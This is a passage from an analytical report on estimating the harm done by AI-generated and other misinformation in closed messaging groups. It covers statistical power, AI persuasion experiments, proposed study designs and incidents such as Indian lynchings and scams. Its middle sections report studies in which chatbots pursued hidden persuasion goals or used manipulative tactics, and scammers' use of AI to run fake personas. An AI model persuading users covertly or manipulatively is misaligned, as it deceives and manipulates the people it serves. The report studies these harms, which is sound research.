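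The main difficulty was getting participants to read or listen to the fact-checks. Some did so without payment, but modest payments increased engagement substantially. Participants who had an incentive became better at judging political and health stories that the fact-checks had not covered, mainly because they grew more sceptical of false ones. Short texts worked better than ordinary podcasts and about as well as the sympathetic podcast. Participants' news habits hardly changed, and they did not check stories more often, but those who received the texts reported complying more with COVID-19 guidance and viewing the government more favourably.

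The South African trial shows that WhatsApp messages can change beliefs if people attend to them for long enough. But its participants were paid to listen, so a harm estimate has to account for how many ordinary recipients would listen. If only a quarter of them open a podcast, applying the effect on paid listeners to everyone who received the file would overestimate the total effect about fourfold.

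### The smallest effect a trial can detect

A trial can miss a real effect because the difference it causes is smaller than the ordinary variation between people. With $n$ people in two equal groups, the smallest effect that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level is, in standard deviations,

$$d = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{4}{n}}$$

The square root is the standard error of the difference. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Adjusting for people's answers before the trial makes $d$ smaller, and uneven groups make it larger.

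| Comparison | People | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil 2022 | 732 | 0.21 |
| Three countries, both treatments against both controls | 2,220 | 0.12 |
| Three countries, one treatment against its control | about 1,110 | 0.17 |
| India 2024, one treatment against its control | about 327 | 0.31 |

The 2022 trial could easily detect a 0.38 drop in recall. Belief is much harder to measure, because not everyone who sees a rumour believes it. Suppose people have an even chance of believing each of the four rumours, independently of the others. The number of rumours they believe then has a standard deviation of one, and the smallest detectable change in that number is 0.21, or about 5 percentage points per rumour.

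Suppose also that the treatment stopped 15% of participants from seeing each rumour. (Recall fell by only about 10 points, but people forget some of what they see.) If a rumour persuades one in ten of the people who see it, the treatment lowers belief by 0.15 × 0.1 = 1.5 points. Detecting that would take about 8,700 people, 12 times as many as took part. For belief to change by 5 points, each rumour would have to persuade about a third of the people who saw it. The rumours could therefore have been very persuasive by the standards of political communication without the 2022 study finding a significant effect. Ventura and Tucker call the study "low-powered".

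A field experiment with a control group of 366 is too small to measure rare harms. In the voice-note scam from the first section, 6 in 10,000 listeners lose money, so even if the whole control group heard the note, the expected number of victims would be 0.2.

A larger experiment on other platforms suggests that low statistical power isn't the full explanation. AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) reports on a trial that cut exposure to untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram by about 70% for three months. The trial had more than 15,000 users in equal groups, enough to detect an effect of about 0.05 standard deviations. It found no measurable effect on belief in false claims, attitudes or polarisation, even among people who had consumed the most misinformation. This is also some evidence against the idea that heavy WhatsApp users benefit from a break. But a relative's forwarded voice note may persuade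 people more than a post from an unreliable page, so the result doesn't settle the question for closed messaging groups.

### Other reasons beliefs may not change

Participants can find the same rumours outside WhatsApp. The 2022 trial recruited everyone through a Facebook advertisement, so they all had at least one other app on which rumours circulated. If half the people who miss a video on WhatsApp see it on Facebook, the trial reduces exposure by only half as much as it appears to. Majumdar and colleagues asked about substitution and found that participants spent more time on offline activities, but they could still hear rumours from neighbours.

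Participants who haven't opened a video may also pick up the rumour in it from other group members' angry text messages. They are unlikely to forward a video they haven't watched, so their relatives may see less of it, but the trial doesn't count this benefit to people outside the study. The controls were probably unaffected, because advertisements across a country the size of Brazil will rarely recruit two people from the same family group. Ventura and colleagues acknowledge that their trial measures only WhatsApp's direct effects and doesn't rule out that malicious actors use the app to organise and mobilise people.

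To measure spillover, researchers can randomise whole groups instead of individuals. They might treat no members in some groups, a quarter in others and three-quarters in the rest, then compare the untreated members across the three. This costs precision, because members of the same group resemble one another. With $m$ participants per group and a correlation of $\rho$ between their answers, the sample is worth only

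$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent people when each group receives a single treatment. With 20 participants per group and a correlation of 0.05, 732 people are worth about 375, and the smallest detectable effect rises from 0.21 to 0.29. Recruiting 20 members of the same closed group would also be much harder than recruiting 732 strangers.

The trials are short compared with the time people take to form political opinions. Three weeks without videos removes only the last few weeks of an exposure that may have lasted for years, and a voter who already believes that an election is rigged doesn't need another clip to keep believing it. People can also judge an unfamiliar rumour by which side it helps, so someone who never saw the claim about blank ballots may still find it plausible. Preventing exposure therefore does not necessarily change people's answers. Ventura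 and colleagues suggest that such partisan reasoning is especially strong at election time. Carney's results fit this, since only people near the middle changed their preferences. A trial that recruited more undecided voters, or tested a subject on which people had no settled view, would be more likely to find an effect.

### Isolating AI-generated content

None of these trials separated AI-generated messages from others, so their results provide little evidence about AI-generated messages in particular. WhatsApp users can choose different download settings for photos, audio and video, but not for genuine and synthetic photos. Encryption also prevents the company from filtering out synthetic media on its servers.

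Removing all multimedia cannot isolate the effect of AI-generated files. If these files accounted for 1.1% of the 0.38 standard deviation reduction in rumour recall, in line with Chauchard and Garimella's estimate of their share of images, removing them alone would reduce recall by about 0.004 standard deviations. A trial would need around 1.8 million people to detect that. AI-generated files could account for much more of the reduction if they are concentrated among the most misleading items, but the trial would still have to be very large.

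A more selective filter might work on the phones of consenting users. Participants would turn off automatic downloads and let research software check each file before it appeared. The software would withhold files it judged to be AI-generated from a random half of participants and the same number of ordinary files from the rest, so that both groups had the same experience of missing files. The researchers would have to correct the measured effect for AI-generated files that the software failed to detect, which may well be the most persuasive ones.

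Even a perfect filter would not measure the harm attributable to AI, because it removes AI-made items without adding the cheapfakes that might have circulated in their place. To make that comparison, researchers have to swap items instead of removing them. Carney's forwarding program suggests a way to do this with participants who agree to join research groups. One copy of a feed would contain the AI-made item, another a human-made item with the same message, and a third neither of them. Varying the version separately for each of 20 items would also give far more comparisons per person than a single three-week treatment.

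A one-way feed would leave out the conversation among members that seemed important in Tamil Nadu. An ethics board is also unlikely to let researchers spread new falsehoods before an election. Researchers could instead use true claims, harmless topics or approved campaign messages, and tell participants afterwards which items AI had made. They would learn whether AI makes such messages more persuasive, but would have to assume the result also applies to deceptive ones.

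## Testing AI persuasion under the conditions of a group chat

Most evidence about AI's persuasive effect comes from online experiments in which one paid participant talks to one chatbot, because field trials on messaging apps have been too small to isolate the effect of AI-generated content. These experiments are large and well controlled, and they find big effects. But unlike members of a group chat, the participants don't know the sender, can't see friends react, and have little chance to scroll past the message, so an analyst has to adjust the results before using them as the effect $e$ in the harm equation.

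### The standard test

Participants first rate how far they agree with a political statement, from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them to a conversation with an AI instructed to change their minds, or to a control condition such as a chat about an unrelated topic. Everyone rates the statement again, and the difference between the two groups' average final ratings is the persuasive effect. An effect of ten points could come from a few people changing their ratings a lot or from everyone changing theirs slightly, so it doesn't show how many people switched sides.

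In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Models told to supply facts and evidence had an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models given a basic instruction to be persuasive. No other strategy, including storytelling and moral appeals, had as large an effect. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points.

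The fact-heavy conversations were also less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people, though, because instructing a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive.

The most relevant comparison for group chats is between having a conversation with the AI and reading a single 200-word message from it. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading its message, and for GPT-4.5 the gap was 52%. That puts the effect of the message alone at about seven points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained.

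*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders using the same kind of test, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. Some returned for a second round after about eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place.

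| Persuader | Effect, in points | Lead of unrestricted AI, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | about 9.7 | 4.2 |

The last row is the most relevant to closed messaging groups. Unrestricted, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. An AI-run account that posted 300 words within a second would be obvious in a neighbourhood group, so it would have to write like the other members and lose this advantage. It might still argue about as well as a coached champion debater, and a campaign could run thousands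 of such accounts.

### Manipulative tactics and political actions

A model that uses more manipulative tactics doesn't necessarily persuade more people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured manipulative tactics and persuasion separately in a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. In some conversations the model was also told to use tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency, while in other conversations it was told not to deceive. A control group instead read cards that argued for one side.

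In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when the model was told to use them, and 8.8% did when it was given only the goal. The two versions changed people's views on policy about equally often, and both did better than the cards. Across conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change. Counting manipulative phrases in donated chats therefore measures how the sender behaves, but it is weak evidence of how many members the messages persuaded.

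The Indian results differed significantly from the British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. For instance, Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action or give up money in the policy and health tasks, although fewer of them became more convinced of their view. But these comparisons used each country's overall rate for each outcome, not how much the AI added to the effect of the cards. Indian participants may have been more willing to sign a petition whatever they had read. The study gives good reason not to apply British figures to India, but the comparisons don't show whether AI is more or less persuasive there.

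In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured people's actions as well as their opinions. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, an AI tried to get participants to sign a real petition with their name and email address. It raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Supplying information was among the best ways to change opinions, but in the second experiment it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures.

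The paper reports no correlation between a version's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. This is weak evidence, because one experiment had only 15 versions and the other only eight. In the experiment with eight versions, the correlation was 0.18, with a rough 95% interval from −0.60 to 0.79. It may matter more here that, in an exploratory result, opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already did. A party's WhatsApp group is full of people who already agree, so a test that measures only opinions could miss most of what AI-generated messages do there.

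### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments, the researchers arranged for a persuasive conversation to take place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when it has to arise naturally. They built a general-purpose chatbot similar to ChatGPT, recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and paid them to complete tasks with it for four weeks so that they would get used to it. In August 2026 they randomly assigned 3,160 of these people to three groups:

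- **Covert persuasion (1,422 people).** For eight weeks, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. It was to do so briefly, and at most once per conversation.
- **Control (1,106 people).** The chatbot had no such instructions.
- **One open conversation (632 people).** These participants also used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. In the final survey they had a single conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view.

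Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits naturally into talk about jobs and money. They paid participants $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations. Even so, after five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered the topic. The researchers then added an economics story and economic topic suggestions to everyone's version of the platform, which raised the share to 60% by the end. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

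| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations (95% interval) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, in percentage points (95% interval) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Typical number of words about basic income per conversation | 54 | 212 |

Low exposure explains only part of the tenfold gap. Being in the covert group raised the chance of having at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the group's overall effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on people who had such a conversation because of the treatment, which is a fifth of the effect of open persuasion. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing mention is much weaker than a sustained argument.

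Timing probably explains some of the rest. The survey measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, but a covert mention could have come weeks before the survey. If the open conversation's effect had faded as much as in the 2025 British experiments, it would have been about 0.14 after a month, or four times the covert effect instead of ten. The researchers cancelled a second survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how long either effect lasted.

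The covert chatbot also had a commercial drawback. Its users were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the platform felt biased or was trying to persuade them, and they were slightly less willing to keep using it.

The 60% exposure figure doesn't apply to closed messaging groups. Exposure through a chatbot depends on the user mentioning money, but a forwarded video arrives whether or not anyone wanted to discuss the subject. The weak effect of brief mentions is more relevant, since much group content is also brief.

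### A forwarded item from a known sender

A forwarded message should have a smaller effect than a dialogue, because readers can't get answers to their objections or ask for more facts. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a single message was about 30% less persuasive than a conversation. The reduction is probably larger for forwarded messages, which are often much shorter than 200 words.

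A familiar sender probably pushes the effect the other way. *Social Debunking of Misinformation on WhatsApp* (Pasquetto, Jahani and colleagues, 2022) found that users were more likely to pass on a debunking message if it came from someone close to them or someone who shared their politics. This finding is about forwarding true messages, so it supports the direction of the effect on belief but doesn't show its size.

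In *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025) varied the sender and the type of chat in an experiment with 2,580 British WhatsApp users. Each participant saw a realistic mock-up of a WhatsApp message and imagined that a relative, a friend or an acquaintance had posted it, either one-to-one or in a small or large group. The main results did not depend on the sender or the group's size. But the mock-ups blurred the sender's name and picture, and imagining that a relative sent a message is a weak substitute for receiving one from a real relative.

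In the main results, adding the BBC News logo and a link raised a message's perceived accuracy by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 4, and people responded to false messages with the logo much as they did to true ones. Participants who saw the logo were also more likely to say they would stay silent. AI makes it easy to fake a news broadcast, so a test should include messages that imitate news outlets by using their logos or presenters, as well as messages from personal senders.

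### Other members' reactions

Other group members' reactions can strengthen or weaken a message's persuasive effect. In *“I Don’t Think That’s True, Bro!” Social Corrections of Misinformation in India*, Badrinathan and Chauchard (2024) tested corrections by other users in an online experiment with about 5,100 people. The corrections substantially reduced belief in false claims. Participants saw them in WhatsApp threads, according to BOOM's *How to be a fact checking warrior on WhatsApp*. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reports that an unsupported "I don't think that's true, bro" worked about as well as a correction based on a credible fact-check.

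*The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* (Altay, Andı and colleagues, 2025), a later experiment that Badrinathan also worked on, found much smaller effects. The researchers showed 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the UK nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false. Some participants also saw short comments debunking four of the false posts. In India, the comments lowered belief and willingness to share by 5% to 12%. Across the three countries, only two of the 12 effects were statistically significant, both among Indians who saw comments linking to a fact-check.

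The two experiments may have had different results because of the setting, since a doubt raised in a WhatsApp thread could influence people more than a stranger's comment on Facebook. The claims also differed, and the Facebook experiment had only about 330 people per condition in each country, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

However, members of real groups rarely make such corrections. *Community-Driven Fact-Checking on WhatsApp* (Garimella, 2023) found this in both public and private groups. Nieman Lab's *Conflict avoidance keeps people from calling out misinformation in messaging groups* (2022) describes people who recognise vaccine misinformation but say nothing, and points out that silence in a family or school group can look like acceptance.

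AI-run accounts could also supply the reactions. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, put 480 Japanese participants in text chats where one AI argued for healthier eating. In most of the chats, a second AI called Yuu joined as a fellow listener and at first raised doubts. When Yuu was persuaded halfway through, participants changed their attitudes more than those who had talked to the persuader alone. When Yuu stayed unconvinced, they changed less. The effect was largest when Yuu had first chatted with the participant about everyday habits.

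The chat interface labeled Yuu a "dialogue agent", so participants could tell it was software. A disguised account might have more influence, especially after months of friendly messages. But few people object to eating better, and political opinions are probably harder to shift.

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports that the consensus in groups of people and AI agents shifted with the share of agents. People were less willing to adopt suggestions from partners they judged to be AI, but this reluctance was weaker when there were many agents. The researchers did not randomly assign these judgements, so people may have suspected some partners of being AI because their messages were unconvincing.

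An AI member could also make a group less one-sided. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), groups of four or five people discussed AI in healthcare for ten minutes while a bot introduced arguments nobody had mentioned. The bot widened the range of arguments discussed, even when participants knew it was an AI. The second experiment had 2,611 participants, which shows that researchers can run live group experiments on a large scale. However, the participants were strangers who had just met in an online waiting room.

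### Sound, language, repetition and attention

Audio and video might increase persuasion, but the evidence is mixed. Pasquetto and colleagues found that audio debunking messages attracted more interest and corrected beliefs better than text or images. But in the South African trial by Bowles and colleagues, short texts worked better than ordinary podcasts. A 30-second voice note may well benefit from sounding personal, while a long one loses people who would have skimmed a text. Neither study used cloned voices, and the main experiments on AI persuasion used only text.

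The effect of local language is even less certain. A message in someone's own dialect may feel more trustworthy than one in English, but an AI that makes odd mistakes in that dialect could make people suspicious. The large British experiments recruited only people fluent in English, and Altay and colleagues also showed their Indian participants posts in English. A test in India should at least compare the same item in English, Hindi and a regional language.

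Velez and colleagues found no sign that repetition increased the effect. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but their attitudes moved no further. Both averages are small, and every repeat came from the same chatbot. Hearing a rumour from five relatives could have a much larger effect, because it looks as if five people have separately concluded that it is true.

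When people can ignore a message, its average effect across all recipients is lower. Survey experiments largely remove that option. Vaccari and colleagues, for example, kept participants on the page with the message for at least 30 seconds. But $N$ in the harm equation already excludes people who never look at the message, so an analyst who combines it with an effect averaged over all recipients discounts for non-readers twice.

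Knowing that a message comes from an AI could also put people off. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, described campaign contacts to 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK. People judged contact from an AI chatbot less acceptable than contact from a human campaigner, more threatening to their freedom and more damaging to trust in the organisation behind it. But they were reacting to descriptions that openly mentioned AI. A forwarded cloned voice comes with no such warning, so it won't put people off in this way unless somebody notices that it is AI-generated.

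### A test that resembles a group chat

A better experiment would take place in the participants' own WhatsApp groups, with every member's agreement, and would last about a month. Members would know that some messages were part of a study, but not which ones. It could work as follows:

1. **Choose real items.** Researchers draw claims at random from donated or public-group messages, giving widely shared ones a higher chance of selection, and add some from tiplines. They can also ask participants for recent forwards, as the Shorenstein Center, a research centre at Harvard, did in an earlier study. Only a third of the forwards it collected contained a link to a news outlet, website or similar source, so most test items shouldn't have one either.
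2. **Make two versions of each claim.** One team uses AI and another works by hand, with the same brief and the same budget. For a voice note, this could mean a clone and an actor. Some pairs should have equal length, to show whether AI is better at wording the claim. Others should leave length free, to show what each team would really send.
3. **Randomise within groups.** As in the one-way feeds proposed earlier, each group gets a random mix of AI-made items, human-made items and claims left out. A regular member posts half of the items, and an unfamiliar account posts the other half.
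4. **Leave attention free.** Researchers pay participants for answering surveys, not for reading messages. The items appear among ordinary chat, with the forwarding label they would normally carry. The label may not work as a warning, since Chadwick, in *Misinformation on personal messaging*, reports that people who often use larger groups are more likely to misunderstand it.
5. **Record reactions and forwarding.** Participants can forward anything they like to a second group that belongs to the study. This is better than asking whether they would share it. In the experiment by Vaccari and colleagues, the average answer to that question fell between "definitely not" and "probably not", yet rumours on WhatsApp clearly do spread.
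6. **Measure twice.** A survey soon after the last message asks about all the claims, including those the group never received, and about related actions such as signing a petition. Another survey follows four to six weeks later.

Some groups could also include a disclosed AI member that joins the discussion. Randomly varying whether a member expresses doubt about an item would show how much other people's reactions matter.

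### How many people and how many claims

The required sample depends mainly on which comparison the researchers care about. Suppose that reading the human-made version changes belief by 0.2 standard deviations, the AI-made version is 25% more persuasive, half the recipients read each item, and 40% of the effect remains after a month. With the formula from the field experiments, an 80% chance of detecting each difference would require these numbers of people in two equal groups, if each person provided one answer:

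| Comparison | Expected difference | People, without earlier surveys | People, with earlier surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-made item against no item | 0.10 | 3,136 | 784 |
| AI-made against human-made | 0.025 | 50,176 | 12,544 |
| AI-made against human-made, a month later | 0.01 | 313,600 | 78,400 |

The last column assumes that asking about people's attitudes beforehand makes the estimate as precise as having about four times as many participants. Velez and colleagues achieved roughly this gain with six earlier measurements. The gain would be smaller for unfamiliar rumours, on which people have no settled opinion. Researchers shouldn't ask about the exact rumour in advance, since that would expose people to it and make them think about whether it is true.

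Testing several claims per person further reduces the number of participants needed. If each participant's groupmates post eight of the study's items, half AI-made and half human-made, and answers about different claims are unrelated, 1,568 people can provide the 12,544 answers. But members of the same group resemble each other, so with five participants per group and a within-group correlation of 0.05, the study needs 20% more people. If 19% drop out, as in the chatbot experiment, it needs about 2,300 people in 460 groups.

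The study needs enough claims as well as enough participants, because AI's advantage may differ from claim to claim. For example, AI might greatly improve a fake speech but do nothing for a doctored receipt. If its advantage varies between claims with a standard deviation of 0.05, the researchers need at least 31 claims to detect an average advantage of 0.025, however many people take part. With 60 claims and 2,300 people, the smallest average advantage they could reliably detect would be about 0.03.

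A study of this size could show whether the items have any lasting effect, but not whether any extra effect of the AI-made items lasts. It would probably also be too small to show whether a familiar sender helps AI-made items more than human-made ones, because detecting such a difference takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall difference of the same size.

### Ethical limits

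The most serious problem is that participants in a live group can forward an item to anyone. A convincing false voice note could spread outside the study within minutes, and the researchers couldn't recall it or see where it had gone. As with the one-way feeds, researchers therefore shouldn't test false claims in real groups. They can instead use a simulated chat that participants can't copy from.

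If the simulation also includes true claims, it can show whether AI makes false claims more persuasive by about the same amount as true ones. If the increase is much larger for false claims, the live test underestimates the danger.

Researchers also can't both correct a false belief promptly and measure how long it lasts. Altay and colleagues corrected all their false posts at the end of the survey, with links to fact-checks. Leaving some participants misinformed for a month would give better data on persistence, but it is hard to defend when the claims involve health, money or voting. The follow-up should cover true and harmless claims only.

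A debriefing has to reach people who drop out, so the researchers should send it to every participant instead of placing it on the last page of the survey. They should also check that people understood it. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. Tests of false political claims should not run during election campaigns. Vaccari and colleagues waited until after England's local elections to show people false messages about voter identification.

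Asking every member for permission changes the result. Members who know about the study may read more suspiciously, and groups where everyone agrees to take part are probably friendlier and less political than most. Researchers can estimate the effect of suspicion by telling some groups only that the study is about everyday messaging, if an ethics board approves and the researchers explain the full purpose afterwards.

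An ethical test can't reproduce the worst outcomes, such as the loss of someone's savings or violence between neighbours. Researchers can use smaller stakes, as Akbulut and colleagues did when they let participants risk a small bonus on an invented investment.

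## Tracing harm back from known incidents

To study harms too serious to reproduce in a test, researchers can start from a documented loss and trace the steps back to the production of a message, asking whether the message contributed to the loss and whether AI made a difference. They can learn a lot about single cases this way, but not how often a message leads to harm, because they never look at the groups that received it and did nothing.

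### From the loss to the message

The work has five steps:

1. **Confirm the event.** Researchers look for a police, hospital, bank or court record of what happened, when and to whom. Ten newspaper articles that repeat one police statement count as one source.
2. **Recover the item.** Victims, relatives, police and court files can supply the actual message, and so can a tipline. A description isn't enough, because "a kidnapping video" could be any of several.
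3. **Date its copies.** Only a copy that arrived before the decision can have influenced it. Mobs also use WhatsApp to defend their violence and share images of it, as a report from the LSE, a London university, points out. Police who search a phone afterwards may therefore find messages that played no part.
4. **Test whether AI made it.** The original file gives a detector its best chance. For a written script, an AI company's record of what a gang asked its model to write is much better evidence than any text detector.
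5. **Ask what would have happened without it.** The loss might have occurred without the message, or a version made without AI might have worked just as well.

The evidence that a message contributed can be weak or strong. This scale runs from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | In a mob killing | In an investment fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Coincidence in time | The rumour was going around the region that month | Fake endorsements were going around when the victim lost money |
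| Dated copies nearby | Village groups received it before the attack | The victim's group received it before the payment |
| The person saw it | An attacker forwarded it beforehand | The victim replied to it |
| The person cited it | Witnesses heard attackers repeat its details | The victim mentioned it to a relative before paying |
| A documented decision | An attacker wrote that he was going to stop a car because of it | The victim asked the group where to send money and paid minutes later |

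Statements made after an incident deserve less weight than records from before it. For example, a man on trial for murder has reason to blame a video, and someone who has lost their savings to a scam may prefer to believe that the fake was flawless.

### The child-kidnapping rumours in India

In 2017 and 2018, mobs in India killed dozens of people they mistook for child kidnappers. These cases did not involve generative AI, so they show how much damage ordinary editing and false captions can do.

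Even the number of deaths is uncertain. IndiaSpend, a data journalism outlet, counted 33 deaths in 69 attacks between January 2017 and 5 July 2018, in an analysis republished as BOOM's *Child-Lifting Rumours* (2018), but its figures for the two years, 11 and 24, add up to 35. BBC's *Social media rumours in India* gives 31 deaths in 23 incidents over two years. The BBC counted only fatal attacks, which explains most of the gap between its 23 incidents and IndiaSpend's 69. Both teams relied on English-language news, so they probably missed attacks that only local papers covered. The home ministry's figures on lynchings did not include motives.

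IndiaSpend attributed 77% of the 69 attacks to rumours on social media, but identified WhatsApp as the source in only 19. A similar analysis, cited by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, attributed 16 of 74 cases to suspicion alone or to rumours that had not spread on social media, so some of these attacks apparently happened without any online message.

One of the best-documented cases is the killing of five men in the village of Rainpada in July 2018, which a reporter reconstructed for an article on the Pulitzer Center website. The men, who belonged to a nomadic community, got off a bus and gave a biscuit to a young girl. A crowd questioned them, and some villagers locked them in an office for their own safety, but a mob broke in and beat them to death.

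Kidnapping rumours had been going around on WhatsApp for about a week. Police had a video that they believed had stoked the fear. In it, a voice warned parents about kidnappers over photos of dead children, who had died in a chemical attack in Syria in 2013. The police could not find out who had started the rumour. Unless someone can show that the attackers had watched the video, the case rates no higher than the second row of the scale. The victims' community had also faced hostility long before anyone in the village had WhatsApp.

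Another video shows how long an item can stay dangerous. In 2016 a Pakistani charity made a safety film in which a man on a motorbike snatches a boy, then returns him and holds up a warning to parents. Somebody cut off the ending. Karen Rebelo, a fact-checker at BOOM, found the full version and published a correction in May 2017, after reports had linked the clip to seven deaths in the state of Jharkhand. A year later the clip went viral again, and reports linked it to further killings in Tamil Nadu and Assam. An analyst who dated the clip from its 2018 copies would miss the earlier deaths.

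The edit took no special skill. If a gang made the same clip with a video generator today, just as many people could die, but almost none of the deaths would be attributable to AI. AI would matter more if it let someone produce a convincing local version for every district.

Even a long criminal case may not settle what a message contributed to the harm. In June 2018, a mob in the Karbi Anglong district of Assam killed two men who had driven there from Guwahati. Police looked for the person who filmed the attack by tracing more than 300 people who had shared videos of it, according to EastMojo's *Centre returns anti-lynching bills of Rajasthan, Manipur for clarification* (2026). Forensic staff examined nearly 140 exhibits. At trial, more than half of the witnesses who had earlier implicated some of the accused withdrew their accounts.

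In April 2026 the court convicted 20 people of murder and acquitted 25. Dey's *A rumour, a lynching in India and a long wait for justice* reports that the court found a rumour about child abductors had spread in the area and at least 50 people had joined the attack. But a murder conviction depends on who struck the victims, and prosecutors don't have to prove which message the attackers had read. According to NDTV's *Karbi Anglong Lynching Case*, police alleged in 2018 that a man had phoned villagers and told them to stop the car because it was carrying kidnappers. If that is true, a phone call set off the attack, and WhatsApp contributed at most by making villagers more likely to believe the caller.

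A rumour can also be a pretext for violence. The Caravan's *A Jharkhand government probe into 2017 lynchings* describes an official inquiry that blamed kidnapping rumours for two attacks, and reports that in one of them, at Nagadih, a group had used the rumour as "subterfuge". Dey reports that the national government said no evidence linked the killings to online rumours, yet its IT ministry publicly blamed WhatsApp messages.

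Researchers could make progress by comparing villages where mobs attacked someone with similar villages where they did not. Suppose they find dated copies of a kidnapping video in 18 of 20 villages with an attack and in 60 of 100 without one. The odds ratio is

$$\frac{18/2}{60/40} = 6$$

Because attacks are rare, this means villages with the video had about six times the risk of an attack. If the villages were otherwise alike, about five-sixths of the attacks in villages with the video would not have happened without it. If 90 of the 100 peaceful villages had also received the video, the ratio would be 1, and there would be no sign that the video had contributed to the attacks. The researchers would need to look for copies already stored on phones instead of asking people what they remember, since people who lived through an attack will remember a video better than people elsewhere.

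### Investment fraud through chat groups

Fraud is much easier to trace. The loss is a sum of money, a bank can date the payment, and the victim may still have the whole conversation.

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes how one such group worked. A gang, probably based in Cambodia, texted American phone numbers invitations to WhatsApp groups whose names resembled that of a real investment firm. Anyone who joined saw about six accounts discussing investments. One posed as an expert and the others as investors with varying degrees of confidence. The scammers had written every part and used OpenAI's model to translate it all from Chinese in a single block. Eventually the "expert" suggested that the newcomer invest too. One of the invitations went to an OpenAI investigator, so the company could compare what the gang typed into the model with what a target received.

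OpenAI can therefore show that AI was involved, which is very hard to tell from a short message alone, but it doesn't see who paid. To reach the top of the scale, somebody would have to match OpenAI's records with a victim's chat and bank statement.

In 2025, Meta and OpenAI acted together against a Cambodian scam centre. The centre offered people money for liking social media posts and drew them into a scooter-rental pyramid scheme, according to the BBC's *WhatsApp deletes over 6.8m accounts linked to scams, Meta says*. The scammers used ChatGPT for the first WhatsApp message and then moved their targets to Telegram, as Security Affairs' *WhatsApp cracks down on 6.8M scam accounts in global takedown* reports. An investigator who recovered only the WhatsApp chat would see the AI-written message but miss much of what followed.

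Meta also announced that WhatsApp had banned 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025. This figure is a poor measure of harm because Meta says it caught the accounts before the centres could use them.

The best official loss figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre. The categories overlap:

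| Type of complaint, 2025 | Complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| All investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion |
| Cryptocurrency investment fraud | 61,559 | $7.23 billion |
| Investment fraud with a reported AI link | 4,356 | $632 million |
| Investment clubs | about 1,600 | $160 million |

None of these rows measures losses through closed groups. Investment clubs come closest, since victims reach them through social media and messaging apps, but their $160 million is almost certainly too low an estimate. The FBI notes that cryptocurrency scammers also move people to messaging apps and often introduce them to investment groups. The true figure could be several billion dollars, even without counting victims who never complained.

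The AI figure is no more reliable. Complaints with a reported AI link made up 7% of investment losses, and the FBI takes this small share as a sign that many victims don't realise AI was involved. That is probably true of some victims, but the share would also be small if most scammers didn't use AI, and it isn't possible to tell from the complaints which explanation is right. Some of the $632 million may also not involve AI persuasion at all, for instance if a victim mentioned AI because the scammers were selling a fake "AI trading" product.

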